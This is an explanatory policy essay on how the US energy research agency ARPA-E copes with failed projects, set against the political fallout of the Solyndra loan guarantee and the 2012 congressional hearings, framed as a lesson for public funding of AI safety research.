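# Political tolerance of failure at ARPA-E, and what it implies for public funding of AI safety research

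## What is ARPA-E, and why does it fund projects that are likely to fail?

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is a small agency inside the US Department of Energy (DOE). It pays universities, companies and national laboratories to develop energy technologies that are too uncertain to attract ordinary investors, and its first director told Congress to expect many of the ideas to fail. Since 2017 the White House has several times asked Congress to abolish the agency or cut it sharply, but Congress has kept it open. This history is relevant to governments that have begun to fund research on making artificial intelligence systems safe. Some of that research will also fail, and its public funders will need a way to survive the failures that voters and legislators hear about.

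### Origins and method

In its budget request for fiscal year (FY) 2012, ARPA-E traced its origin to 2005, when a bipartisan group of members of Congress asked the National Academies, the non-profit bodies that advise the US government on science, to identify the most urgent threats to the country's technological lead. The Academies responded with *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, released in 2005 and published in final form in 2007. Among many other things, it proposed a new energy agency for research that "industry by itself cannot or will not support", as quoted in a summary by the climate think tank C2ES (2012).

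Congress created ARPA-E in August 2007 through the America COMPETES Act, but gave it no money until 2009. That year it received $15 million from an ordinary spending law and $400 million from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the stimulus passed during the financial crisis. ARPA-E had to commit all of the stimulus money by the end of September 2010. Its first call for ideas, open to any energy topic, drew about 3,700 short proposals. The Department of Energy chose 37 of them for a total of $151 million, as the agency's first director, Arun Majumdar (2010), told a House committee. By June 2026, ARPA-E had provided $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026). Its staff is small, with up to 63 people planned for FY2027 in the Department of Energy's *Advanced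 Research Projects Agency*.

ARPA-E's method comes from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers as program directors for renewable terms of up to three years. Each of them picks a technical problem, designs a research program around it, recommends which projects to fund, and reviews those projects every quarter. Outside experts score the proposals, but program directors need not follow the scores. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of a 2017 National Academies review required by Congress, calculated that 49 percent of the funded projects would not have been funded if proposals had been ranked strictly by score. When two proposals had the same average score, program directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about more.

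DARPA has an advantage that ARPA-E could not copy. As Majumdar pointed out, the Defense Department will always be there to buy what DARPA develops, whereas ARPA-E has to find customers in a private energy market far larger than the whole DOE budget.

### Why a government would pay for long shots

In the current US Code, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—energy*, Congress gives ARPA-E the mission of overcoming "long-term and high-risk technological barriers" in energy. The goals are to cut energy imports and emissions, raise efficiency, improve the handling of radioactive waste, make the energy system more reliable, and keep the country's technological lead. ARPA-E is to pursue these goals in areas that industry "is not likely to undertake because of technical and financial uncertainty".

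The usual explanation for why industry would stay away from these projects is that a firm gets only part of the benefit of what it invents. Competitors copy the idea, customers pay less than it is worth to them, and nobody pays the inventor for cleaner air. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) at Columbia University argues for public energy research because firms therefore invest too little. Risk alone does not explain the underinvestment, since venture capital firms also back companies that mostly fail.

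A made-up example shows how the gap and the risk combine. A program director can support roughly 20 projects at a time, and the average award in the 2017 review was $2.3 million, so a full set costs $46 million. Suppose each project has a 1 in 20 chance of success. On average one succeeds, so the public gains if a success is worth more than $46 million to society. If a private investor could capture a fifth of that value, a success would have to be worth more than $230 million to society for the investor to profit. An idea worth $100 million to society would then be a good bet for the government and a bad one for the investor, even though on average 19 of the 20 projects would fail in either case. The argument applies only to ideas between these two thresholds, and it does not justify funding a project merely because it is risky.

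Long development times widen the gap. The news outlet Grist described energy inventions that need years or even decades of scaling up before they earn a profit, and many never find money for the stretch between a working experiment and a business, known in the field as the "valley of death". Majumdar had put the period at 10 to 15 years at least when he defended the agency's budget before a House subcommittee. In his written statement, *ARPA-E*, Majumdar (2011) acknowledged that many of the ideas would fail, but said the country could still benefit greatly if a fraction of them succeeded. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues have since argued that this way of funding fits research with a practical mission on technologies at the start of their "S-curve", the slow early phase before performance climbs quickly, when good ideas have trouble finding backers.

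Critics have disputed the premise that private money is missing. In its 2017 budget proposal, the Trump administration argued that the "private sector is better positioned" to advance disruptive energy research, Inside Climate News reported. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained more narrowly that too many early grants went to companies that had already raised private money for similar technology, according to The Independent's *Donald Trump’s plan to scrap key climate change research institute*. The second objection is harder to answer because, even if private money is missing for disruptive research, ARPA-E may not be funding the projects that lack it.

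Some of the agency's own figures can be read either way. Majumdar reported that the first 37 teams raised about $30 million from private investors within two months of their selection, and he took this as a sign that ARPA-E's backing lowers the risk for investors. A sceptic could answer that investors who moved so quickly were probably interested already. But the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found that most of the funded projects were at or before proof of concept, and that without ARPA-E they would have stopped or taken at least a decade to reach the market. This is fairly weak evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants.

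Congress has responded by tightening the rules. Under amendments that took effect in 2011, applicants must disclose earlier efforts and investments in the same technology, and ARPA-E must explain to Congress each case in which it funds an area where industry is already active. In December 2020 Congress added that an applicant must either show sufficient attempts to raise private finance or indicate that the project is not commercially viable by itself. The second option is a weak filter, because every applicant has an incentive to say that its project is not viable without the grant.

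### Four things that people call failure

"Failure" at ARPA-E can mean a missed technical target, a project that the agency ends early, the collapse of a company it once funded, or misconduct in awarding or spending the money. These differ in who is at fault and how likely the public is to hear of them.

A technical failure is a project that does not reach its scientific or engineering goal. Such failures are a normal result of ARPA-E's method, and the agency can see them coming because a program director rates every project each quarter as green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (has missed a milestone on which its continuation depends). In the data that the National Academies' committee analysed, 55 percent of the quarterly ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. A missed milestone often leads to a discussion of the reasons, after which the program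 director may move the date, lower the target or drop it. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted along the way. Because a project can finish in good standing against targets that changed after it began, it is hard for outsiders to count technical failures. A missed target can still be useful to other researchers if they learn of it, and a second National Academies committee has urged ARPA-E to communicate the lessons of projects that missed their milestones, according to the Academies' news release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026).

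An early termination is a decision by ARPA-E to stop funding a project before its planned end. By law, the director is responsible for ending programmes that do not meet their goals, and program directors recommend which projects to stop. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) contrasts this with most public research funders, whose staff make a grant and then seldom intervene. The 2017 committee counted 25 early terminations, against 440 completed projects in one passage and 234 in another, so the share was somewhere between 6 and 11 percent. All but three of the 25 ended on a red rating, but red did not mean automatic closure, and some projects with several red quarters in a row recovered and ran to full term. Majumdar promised Congress that the money from terminated projects would go back to the Treasury. A termination is a sign that the agency is doing its job, but an opponent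 can count it as a mistake in the original choice.

A company's collapse comes later, sometimes years after the award, and may have little to do with the research. It is also more visible to the public than a missed efficiency target. Natron Energy received ARPA-E money to develop sodium-ion batteries, announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina in 2024, and shut down in 2025 after it failed to find investors. Grist blamed Donald Trump's re-election, which cooled private interest in electric vehicles. ARPA-E lost nothing more when Natron closed, because it makes awards rather than loans. By contrast, DOE had guaranteed the debt of the solar manufacturer Solyndra under a separate loan programme, which exposed it to further losses when Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011.

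Misconduct and favouritism, where recipients misspend their awards or officials choose recipients for the wrong reasons, are the one kind of failure that no argument about risk can excuse. So far, auditors have found mostly weak supervision at ARPA-E. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's 2026 report, auditors in 2011 questioned about $280,000 of costs at two recipients. They attributed gaps in the agency's written policies, including its policy on ending failing projects, to the rush to commit stimulus money. In the 2026 audit, they checked 20 awards against the rule that products from ARPA-E inventions must be made largely in the United States. For nine of them, the agency had either made no site visits or could not document them. It was also not verifying what recipients reported about where they manufactured. The auditors found no unreported inventions. They selected the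 20 awards by judgement, so the share without documented visits can't be generalised to the whole portfolio.

Program directors' freedom to back unusual ideas also exposes ARPA-E to charges of favouritism. An agency that funded strictly by score could defend any award by showing the ranking. For about half of its projects, ARPA-E instead has to defend a program director's judgement after the outcome is known.

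### How the agency gets its money

Whether any of these failures hurts ARPA-E depends largely on Congress, which sets the agency's funding each year. The US fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. The process is supposed to start early in the preceding calendar year, when the president sends Congress a budget request, a spending plan for the whole government. The request often shapes the debate, but it does not bind Congress.

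The House and the Senate then write their own bills. Each chamber has an appropriations committee with twelve subcommittees, and the one for energy and water development proposes a figure for ARPA-E. The full committee votes on the bill, followed by the whole chamber. The two chambers usually propose different amounts, so their negotiators agree on a single text, which often combines several bills. Both chambers must pass that text before it goes to the president, who can only sign or veto the whole of it. A president who vetoed ARPA-E's funding would therefore also have to veto funding for many other programmes. If no law is ready by 1 October, much of the government shuts down unless Congress passes a continuing resolution, which usually holds spending near the previous year's level.

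Congress sets ARPA-E's budget in an appropriations law, and the amount can be far from what the administration requested. For FY2026 the administration proposed a 57 percent cut, which the Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), a group that lobbies for research funding, urged Congress to reject. Congress appropriated $350 million, 24 percent less than the year before. An administration may still try to withhold or delay the money, a practice called impoundment that a 1974 law restricts.

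Authorising an agency is separate from appropriating money for it. An authorising law creates the agency, sets its powers and often suggests how much Congress might spend on it, but provides no money. ARPA-E had no funding for its first year and a half. The gap between its authorised and appropriated funding has never closed. For FY2025, Congress authorised $761 million and appropriated $460 million. Congress can also fund the agency without a current authorisation, as it did for FY2026, after the sums authorised in the statute had ended. Congress could therefore defund ARPA-E without repealing the 2007 law, and a generous authorisation does not guarantee the agency any money.

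Congress has also required ARPA-E's appropriation to be separate from the rest of the department's budget. This prevents the department from quietly absorbing the agency's money into larger programmes, but it also makes the agency easy to single out for cuts. The 2017 committee reported that ARPA-E commits the full cost of a project, often three years of work, from the appropriation of the year in which the project starts, in case the next appropriation is zero. DARPA, which faces no such yearly threat and has roughly ten times the budget, can pursue one line of research for decades. The committee thought ARPA-E had little capacity to do the same.

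## What was Solyndra, and why did one failed loan matter so much?

Solyndra, based in Fremont, California, had drawn $527 million of a $535 million federal loan when it filed for bankruptcy in 2011. The money came from the Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office, which finances factories and power plants that private banks consider too new to lend to. Solyndra's loan was worth more than 200 average ARPA-E awards.

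### How the loan worked and how it failed

Congress created the first of the office's programmes in 2005, under President George W. Bush. Borrowers usually borrow from the US Treasury at a lower rate than banks would charge, and the Energy Department guarantees the loan (Mother Jones, *Trump officials claim they gutted this $400 billion climate program. They didn't*, 2026). If the project fails, the department repays the Treasury from money that Congress has appropriated. Each guarantee therefore has a "credit subsidy" cost, which is the estimated long-run cost to the government, allowing for defaults.

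Under the 2005 law, borrowers had to pay that cost themselves. The 2009 stimulus law added a temporary programme, known as section 1705, in which taxpayers paid it. Before the government lent anything, Congress set aside a reserve of about $6 billion to cover defaults, which it later cut to $2.4 billion. Harder (2011) reported in *Risky Business* that the White House budget office expected about one renewable energy project in ten to fail, and that the reserve could cover about five bankruptcies like Solyndra's.

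The Bush administration picked Solyndra from 143 applicants for the first loan, according to Time magazine. The Obama administration approved the loan guarantee for a new factory in September 2009, and Vice President Joe Biden helped announce it. President Obama visited the company in 2010, which gave his opponents a photograph they could later use against him.

Solyndra made cylindrical solar panels that competed with conventional silicon ones. Silicon prices then dropped, and Chinese manufacturers with heavy state subsidies began selling panels at prices Solyndra could not match. As Solyndra weakened, the Energy Department agreed to let private investors collect ahead of taxpayers if the company went bankrupt. Solyndra announced in August 2011 that it would file for bankruptcy, and about 1,100 people lost their jobs. On 8 September, agents from the FBI and the department's inspector general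 raided its offices and took documents and computer drives, according to SBS's *Investigation finds Solyndra leaders repeatedly misled federal officials*, a reprint of a Washington Post article.

### The hearings and the bill

House Republicans were already investigating. Their inquiry lasted 18 months and ended in September 2012, according to *House passes 'No More Solyndras'* (Rustuccia, 2012), so it must have begun about half a year before the bankruptcy. At a hearing six days after the raid, Representative Tim Murphy told Jonathan Silver, who ran the loan office, that "now the taxpayers are on the hook for this". Silver tried to explain that Congress had set aside $2.4 billion for losses, but Murphy cut him off. Both had a point, since the reserve existed and was taxpayers' money. A week later, two Solyndra executives who had agreed to testify told the committee that they would invoke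 their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

The company became an issue in the 2012 presidential campaign. Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, suggested in a debate that half of the office's loans had failed, when more than 95 percent were performing. In August 2012 the Republican majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in a 154-page report that the department had known the loan was "a bad bet from the beginning", according to the Center for Public Integrity (2012).

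The House passed the "No More Solyndras Act" on 14 September 2012 by 245 votes to 161, with 22 Democrats in favour. It would have barred loan guarantees under the 2005 law for any application filed after 2011, required a Treasury review of those already pending, and penalised officials who put private investors ahead of taxpayers. Bobby Rush, a Democrat from Illinois, called it the "No More Innovations Act", according to pv magazine's *US Republicans 'party' after House passage of 'No More Solyndras Act'* (2012). Some opponents of the loans also objected to the bill because it would let the department keep $34 billion of lending authority for companies that had applied in time, according to Downsizing Government's *The 'No More Solyndras Act' Charade* (2012). The bill died in a Senate committee.

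### What the investigators established

The fullest account of the case is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (August 2015), which reports the results of a four-year investigation. The investigation found that Solyndra gave the department "inaccurate and misleading" statements and left out information that mattered to the decision. The inspector general called the conduct of some company officials at best reckless and at worst a deliberate effort to deceive.

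In 2009 Solyndra claimed firm contracts for $2.2 billion of panels over five years, while customers were objecting to the price and privately negotiating discounts. It told Fitch, the agency that rated its credit, that no customer had received a price cut, when all seven of its contract customers already had.

The department had missed warnings in its own files. In June 2009 Solyndra sent it a contract amendment that released one customer from buying $300 million of panels, but the loan officer kept counting the original amount. The company also submitted a spreadsheet with accurate, weaker sales figures, which the loan officers later admitted they had not examined closely. Staff told investigators they had felt "tremendous pressure" to process applications because of interest from the department's leaders, the White House, Congress and the applicants. The inspector general judged the department's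 checks "less than fully effective" but put the main responsibility on Solyndra's officials. But a former FBI agent, hired as an expert in the bankruptcy case to examine the company's books, concluded that the department had been fully aware of the risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Department of Energy knew of Solyndra risks, former FBI agent finds*.

Nobody has established that a crime took place. The investigators and a lead prosecutor in San Francisco reportedly thought they had enough evidence for a case, but the Justice Department decided in 2015 not to bring charges and declined to explain why. Defence lawyers had argued that prosecutors would struggle to present the government as a victim of false statements when its own officials had rushed the approval and overlooked key financial information.

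The charge of favouritism also remains unproven. House Republicans tried to show that George Kaiser, a Solyndra investor and Democratic donor, had influenced the loan, but Bloomberg reported that they could not find a link. The inspector general did not investigate the question, so his report is not evidence either way.

### An ordinary loss or a rigged one?

Some critics saw Solyndra as a case of cronyism. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, alleged in the committee's *Issa Statement on Passage of No More Solyndras Act* (2012) that officials had illegally changed the loan's terms to benefit investors and the president's political supporters. Katie Tubb of the Heritage Foundation made a broader criticism that does not depend on corruption. She argued in Morning Consult's *DOE Program's $3.7 Billion Loan Highlights Lack of Action* (2019) that people who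 spend other people's money for political ends have different motives from private lenders, and that the government should leave this kind of financing to the private sector. The unread spreadsheet is decent evidence for her view, since a bank officer with the bank's own money at stake would probably have read it.

Defenders reply that every lender makes some bad loans and that Solyndra should be judged as part of a portfolio. Private investors also misjudged the company, putting about a billion dollars into it. By the end of September 2025, the loan office had paid out $49.0 billion and had $1.03 billion in actual and estimated losses, or 2.1 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary*. Solyndra accounts for roughly half of those losses.

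Borrowers had also paid $6.2 billion in interest, about six times the losses. That figure is not a profit, because it does not subtract the Treasury's own borrowing costs. The loss rate could still change, since borrowers had repaid only $17.3 billion of the principal. At the end of 2018 the rate was 3.1 percent, which Morning Consult compared with the 0.95 percent of US loans that were then nonperforming. The comparison is rough because the first number covers losses over the programme's whole life, while the second covers loans in trouble on one date.

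The loans also helped to build an industry. Before the programme, nobody in the United States had built a solar photovoltaic plant larger than 100 megawatts, mainly because banks would not finance one. The office guaranteed $6 billion in loans for six of them in 2010 and 2011, and by 2013 private lenders had financed ten more without federal help, according to Inside Climate News' *Embattled DOE Loan Program Restarts Under New Management* (2013). The guarantees may not fully explain this growth, because the cheap panels that helped to ruin Solyndra also made solar plants less expensive to build, and some private lenders might have financed them anyway.

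The defenders are right about the size of the loss, but Solyndra was not simply a good bet that went wrong. Time wrote in 2014 that Republican investigations had found no evidence of wrongdoing. After the inspector general's report a year later, that could no longer be said, at least of the company.

### Why one loss outweighed the gains

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver described the underlying problem 25 years before the bankruptcy. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), he argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. Politicians who expect blame keep dangerous subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others, or join the popular side of an argument. They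 may also give up the freedom to decide for themselves, even when using it could earn them credit.

Suppose, for illustration, that an office backs 30 projects and one in ten fails, as the White House budget office expected. Three fail and 27 succeed. If officials get more than nine times as much blame for each failure as credit for each success, they would have been better off politically lending nothing, even if the 27 successes repay the public many times over.

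Solyndra suggests that the political blame for a failed loan can far outweigh the credit for successful ones. Critics could point to a named company, an exact cost, an empty factory, an FBI raid and a picture of the president. The gains from the solar plants that the loan office supported were spread over electricity customers and later investors, few of whom had reason to thank the office. Solyndra was also the first renewable energy company to receive a guarantee, so the office had no list of successes to set beside it in September 2011.

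The No More Solyndras bill fits Weaver's account of surrendered discretion, since it would have removed the department's power to make this kind of decision. The 22 Democrats who voted for it may have been joining the popular side, although some may simply have disliked the programme. Weaver was writing about politicians rather than civil servants, but the staff of a loan office answer to politicians and can expect to be their scapegoats. Researchers still dispute how far voters punish losses more than they reward gains, but the argument only requires officials to believe that they do.

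### The loan office after Solyndra

The office then went almost two and a half years without closing a new loan or guarantee. Silver left in October 2011, and the office had no permanent head for 18 months. According to *Department of Energy* (2013), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report written during the pause, the department had not closed or conditionally committed to a loan since September 2011, although it had about $51 billion in unused lending authority and $4.4 billion to cover credit subsidy costs.

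Expired authority explains only part of the pause. The section 1705 programme ended on 30 September 2011, but the 2005 programme and a separate one for carmakers had no expiry date and stayed open. Lack of money also explains part of it. Nearly all of the $4.4 billion was reserved for carmakers, while renewable energy and efficiency projects had $170 million, which the department estimated could support about $848 million in guarantees. Solar and wind developers therefore faced a shortage, but carmakers and nuclear companies did not.

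The direct evidence that the department became fearful comes from applicants. Some of those GAO interviewed thought the Solyndra default had made the department more cautious about closing loan guarantees. Most of the carmakers and vehicle loan applicants believed that bad publicity had either made the department more averse to risk or made companies wary of government support. These groups were small, with nine applicants for guarantees and five from the car industry, and a company still waiting for its money has a reason to blame the lender's caution. The same people also complained about slow reviews, burdensome conditions and fees that they would learn only at the end.

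Two other facts suggest that fear was not the only cause. The 2005 programme had issued no guarantees before Solyndra failed, and the last loan to a carmaker was made in March 2011, six months before the bankruptcy. Peter Davidson, who took over the office in May 2013, later attributed the pause to Solyndra, Silver's departure and the stimulus deadline. His explanation is probably the fairest. Fear of blame contributed to the pause, but the evidence does not show how much of the pause would have happened anyway.

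Lending resumed in February 2014 with $6.5 billion in guarantees for two new nuclear reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which Davidson (2015), in *Financing Vogtle*, counted among the office's major achievements. The department had conditionally committed to the project in 2010, so it was hardly a new risk. A call for renewable energy projects followed that spring. Davidson indicated that the new loans would avoid manufacturers like Solyndra, because the department could handle technical risk but not the market forces that determine whether a factory survives. This was a reasonable lesson, and also an example of what Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) call anticipatory blame avoidance, in which officials act before there is anything to blame them for. Time's writer worried that such caution would push the office towards safe projects that did not need its help.

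The loan programme survived Solyndra, but presidents since then have disagreed about whether to keep it. In his first term, Donald Trump asked Congress three times to close the lending programmes, and about $40 billion of lending authority went largely unused apart from another guarantee for Vogtle. Under Joe Biden, the office's capacity grew to almost $400 billion. In January 2026 the second Trump administration said it was cancelling almost $30 billion of Biden-era financing (Natter, 2026, *U.S. is canceling almost $30 billion in Biden-era energy loans*). It also renamed the office and planned to use it for nuclear, geothermal and critical mineral projects. Former officials told Mother Jones that the office had survived in close to its earlier form.

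## Did fear of a similar headline make ARPA-E more cautious?

There is little evidence that it did. ARPA-E belongs to the same department as the loan office, and House Republicans held a hearing on it less than five months after Solyndra announced its bankruptcy. But their main complaint was that ARPA-E took too little risk. Later reviewers found some signs of caution at the agency, but its hiring and its need to show quick results explain them at least as well as Solyndra does.

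### The January 2012 hearing

On 24 January 2012 Majumdar and two government auditors testified under oath before the investigations subcommittee of the House science committee. The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Broun of Georgia, acknowledged that both parties generally supported ARPA-E's goals. The criticism came mainly from a report by his Republican staff, which he attached to his opening statement (Broun 2012, *A Review of the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy*).

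The staff alleged that many awards were not risky enough to need public money. They drew on the working papers of GAO, which published its own review of the agency's first 121 awards the same day. Forty-four of those awards had gone to small and medium-sized companies, and GAO found that 18 of these companies had already raised private money. The staff found five more. Six of GAO's 18 companies used the award to research a new technology, seven to extend earlier work and five to speed up work they were already doing. One company had told ARPA-E there was a good chance its investors would go ahead without the agency, though more slowly.

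The staff also cited technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for a system in normal use. Thirty of the chosen proposals started at level 4 or higher, meaning the inventors had already put the basic components together. More than 60 percent aimed for level 6 or beyond, where developers test a prototype in realistic conditions, and the staff thought private companies regularly paid for such work. They counted 46 proposals that aimed to climb no more than two levels. But if those figures cover all 121 awards, the other 75 aimed to climb at least three levels in two or three years, which is not cautious.

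Frank Rusco of GAO reached a milder conclusion. He said nobody could know whether private investors would have funded any particular project, but they were unlikely to have funded most of them on their own. In most of the 18 cases, the ARPA-E project differed technically from the work that investors had backed. GAO also interviewed some of the runners-up, which ARPA-E would have funded with more money. Eighteen of those interviewed had looked for money elsewhere, and only two had found private backing. Gregory Friedman, the department's inspector general, testified that ARPA-E generally had effective systems for making awards, although its controls on spending were incomplete.

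Paul Tonko of New York, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the staff report had the hallmarks of a "partisan hit piece". Rusco declined to call it that, telling Tonko that the staff's facts came from GAO's papers and that the disagreement was a matter of degree (transcript in House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *A Review of the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy*, 2012).

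Majumdar replied that ARPA-E had "never funded any idea that had been funded by the private sector". He said investors might have backed a company's safer ideas while ARPA-E paid for a riskier one. He overstated this, since GAO had found five companies that used the award to speed up similar work. But by law, ARPA-E is supposed to accelerate "transformational" advances that industry is unlikely to undertake by itself. The two parties disagreed about whether that included work that a company's investors would have paid for later.

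The agency did retreat on expenses. Friedman's auditors had found recipients charging ARPA-E for meetings with bankers and for a fee to appear on a local television programme. ARPA-E at first defended these costs, and its written policy allowed spending on marketing and on meetings with investors. The afternoon before the hearing, it sent the committee a new policy that mentioned neither. Officials probably wanted to avoid a bad headline, but the change concerned expense claims, not the choice of research.

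Solyndra itself came up several times. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether it had any connection with ARPA-E, and Majumdar answered, "Absolutely not." Friedman knew of none either. Two Republicans asked whether the White House had ever contacted the agency about an award, and Majumdar said it had not. One of them, Ralph Hall, chairman of the full science committee, also suggested that ARPA-E could avoid suspicions of cronyism by not funding companies with extensive private backing.

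Hall's advice would have pushed the agency towards inventions that investors had turned down, and so towards more technical risk. The American Institute of Physics's summary, *House Science Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight Holds Hearing* (2012), recorded that most of the members' questions were about whether private money would have paid for the projects anyway. ARPA-E could not have placated this subcommittee by choosing safer projects.

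### The March 2012 hearing

Two months later Majumdar appeared before the House subcommittee that drafts ARPA-E's appropriation, with a representative of the loan programme. In *Hearing on the Fiscal Year 2013 Budget Request for Loan Guarantee Programs*, the chairman, Frelinghuysen (2012), told the loan official to expect hard questions because the controversy that began with Solyndra was spreading to other companies. But he praised ARPA-E for making "tough decisions" under political pressure, including ending projects that were not achieving their goals, and encouraged the rest of the department to learn from it.

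Majumdar (2012) had given grounds for that praise in *Catalyzing Energy Breakthroughs to Secure America's Future*, which stressed that ARPA-E ends projects that miss their "go/no-go" milestones. Frelinghuysen, a Republican, accepted the terminations as good stewardship, not bad choices by the agency.

His praise did not protect the budget. The administration had requested $350 million for FY2013, but a few weeks after the hearing House Republicans offered $200 million, as Roll Call's *Energy* reported. That was 27 percent less than ARPA-E's funding at the time. But Frelinghuysen's stated objection was that the request favoured renewable energy over fossil and nuclear research, and he did not complain about failed projects. Congress had also just raised ARPA-E's appropriation by 53 percent, to $275 million for FY2012, while the Solyndra scandal was in the news.

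### How much ARPA-E could lose

Solyndra's loan equals about 217 average ARPA-E awards. By March 2012, ARPA-E had awarded just over $520 million to 180 projects, slightly less than the $527 million that Solyndra alone had drawn. Even if all 180 projects had produced nothing, ARPA-E would have lost less than the government lent Solyndra.

ARPA-E can also stop paying partway through a project. Recipients ask for reimbursement as they spend, and by mid-January 2012 they had spent about $220 million of the $448 million the agency had approved. Solyndra had drawn almost all of its loan before the company shut down.

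The agency also funds several approaches within each technical area. When McNerney asked whether ARPA-E picked winners, Majumdar described its battery programme, which supported 15 different approaches to a battery with twice the energy density of existing ones at a third of the cost. The programme could still succeed if 14 of them failed. The loan office had a portfolio too, but half a billion dollars of it had gone to one factory.

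### Two grantees that failed

A small award can still tie ARPA-E to a large failure. Beacon Power, which made flywheels that store energy in a spinning rotor, received a $2.8 million grant from ARPA-E, a $24 million grant from another Energy Department office and a $43 million loan guarantee, all within seven months. It then filed for bankruptcy. At the January hearing Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, asked why three offices had paid for what looked like the same technology.

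Majumdar answered that the $24 million grant was for power storage, while ARPA-E was paying for energy storage. Power storage keeps the grid's frequency steady through short bursts. Energy storage would absorb a large gust of wind power and hold it for an hour. He compared power to a car's engine and energy to the size of its petrol tank. Rohrabacher said he was not expert enough to judge the distinction and asked whether taxpayers would get any money back. Majumdar replied that Beacon was restructuring, not closing, and that it was still meeting its ARPA-E milestones and paying its share of the costs.

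The bankruptcy gave ARPA-E a good excuse to end the project, but the agency did not use it. This is only modest evidence that fear did not make it more cautious, because stopping a project that was on schedule could have started a different dispute. The exchange also ended mildly, with Rohrabacher congratulating the witnesses on their work. Another Republican, Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland, had said he would gladly vote to give ARPA-E more money.

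The closure of the battery company Natron Energy in 2025 could have embarrassed ARPA-E more, because Natron had promised such a large factory. Grist did not blame ARPA-E for choosing the company, but it specialises in climate news, so its account is a poor guide to how the agency's opponents saw the closure. Neither case gave ARPA-E anything like Solyndra's notoriety, probably because neither left it with an unpaid loan.

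### What ARPA-E funded after Solyndra

The claim that the fear spread to ARPA-E rests on opinion. ITIF's *Dispatch from the ARPA-E Summit 2012* (2012), a commentary by a technology policy think tank, argued that a few early failures, including Solyndra and Beacon, were scaring policymakers away from clean energy. Its examples were loan guarantees and tax incentives. Bart Gordon, a former Democratic congressman who helped create ARPA-E, told Roll Call that the agency was "very fragile" because one bad year of appropriations would drive away its short-term staff. That is a reason to be careful, but neither Gordon nor ITIF gave an example of a project that ARPA-E had avoided. Majumdar did not mention the agency becoming more cautious in his 2012 testimony, though he had an obvious interest in not doing so.

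ARPA-E's actions are better evidence than these statements. On 29 September 2011, three weeks after the FBI raided Solyndra, the agency announced 60 new projects worth $156 million, including attempts to engineer crops such as tobacco and pine to produce fuel. But it had chosen the topics before the bankruptcy, in a call for proposals issued in April 2011. Its decision in March 2012 is more telling because it came after the bankruptcy. ARPA-E invited proposals on any energy topic and set aside $150 million for them, more than half of that year's appropriation. It has issued an open call every three years since then and plans another for 2027, according to the Department of Energy.

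Companies led a smaller share of ARPA-E's projects in September 2011 than in earlier rounds, but this is weak evidence of fear. In GAO's review of the first three funding rounds, companies received 66 of the 121 awards, or 55 percent. They led only 35 percent of the 60 projects announced in September 2011, and universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations led the rest. The drop is unlikely to be chance, and a nervous agency might well prefer university projects because they leave no empty factory behind when they fail. But ARPA-E had probably chosen most of the September projects before Solyndra collapsed at the end of August, and topics such as crop engineering naturally attract universities.

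The National Academies' 2017 count of 25 early terminations is a single total, so it can't show whether terminations became more or less frequent after 2011. Even yearly counts would be hard to interpret, because an agency can become more cautious without its termination rate changing. For example, if 20 of an agency's 100 projects are failing and it stops half of them, its termination rate is 10 percent. If it then becomes fearful and picks safer projects, so that only 10 fail, and it stops all 10 to show that it is vigilant, the rate is still 10 percent.

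More recent spending does not suggest that ARPA-E has become more cautious. It put $134 million into nuclear fusion over 12 years and in 2026 planned to spend $135 million on it in 18 months, about eight times the yearly rate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Energy Department Research Arm Makes Big Bets on Fusion and Quantum* (2026). But fusion has also become a more popular bet. Conner Prochaska, ARPA-E's director, counted 12 commercial fusion firms in 2014 and more than 45 in 2026. A better sign of appetite for risk may be FASTER, a scheme ARPA-E began testing in December 2026. *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026) reports that the scheme aims to speed up funding decisions and find opportunities outside the established programmes.

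### What two reviews found

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which Congress had required, described a culture that encouraged risk. Its committee attributed this to directors who protected their staff and to program directors with wide authority over their projects. Staff practised "constructive confrontation", borrowed from the chipmaker Intel, in which colleagues attack each other's ideas without making it personal. Several former program directors told the committee that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it.

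The committee's chair, Pradeep Khosla, judged that ARPA-E was taking an adequate level of risk, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*. The committee wanted the agency to keep its "high-risk culture" and to compile lessons from terminated projects. One member, Schick, told Inside Climate News that stopping a project after learning that it can't work is not a failure, but that "it's a failure if you keep going."

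These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that Solyndra frightened ARPA-E, but they don't come from a before-and-after comparison. The committee had data on ARPA-E's first six years and relied heavily on interviews with people who had worked there, who may remember the agency as bolder than it was. The members also had to reassure the public about the opposite concern, and Inside Climate News noted that they were careful to deny that the agency was taking excessive risks with taxpayers' money.

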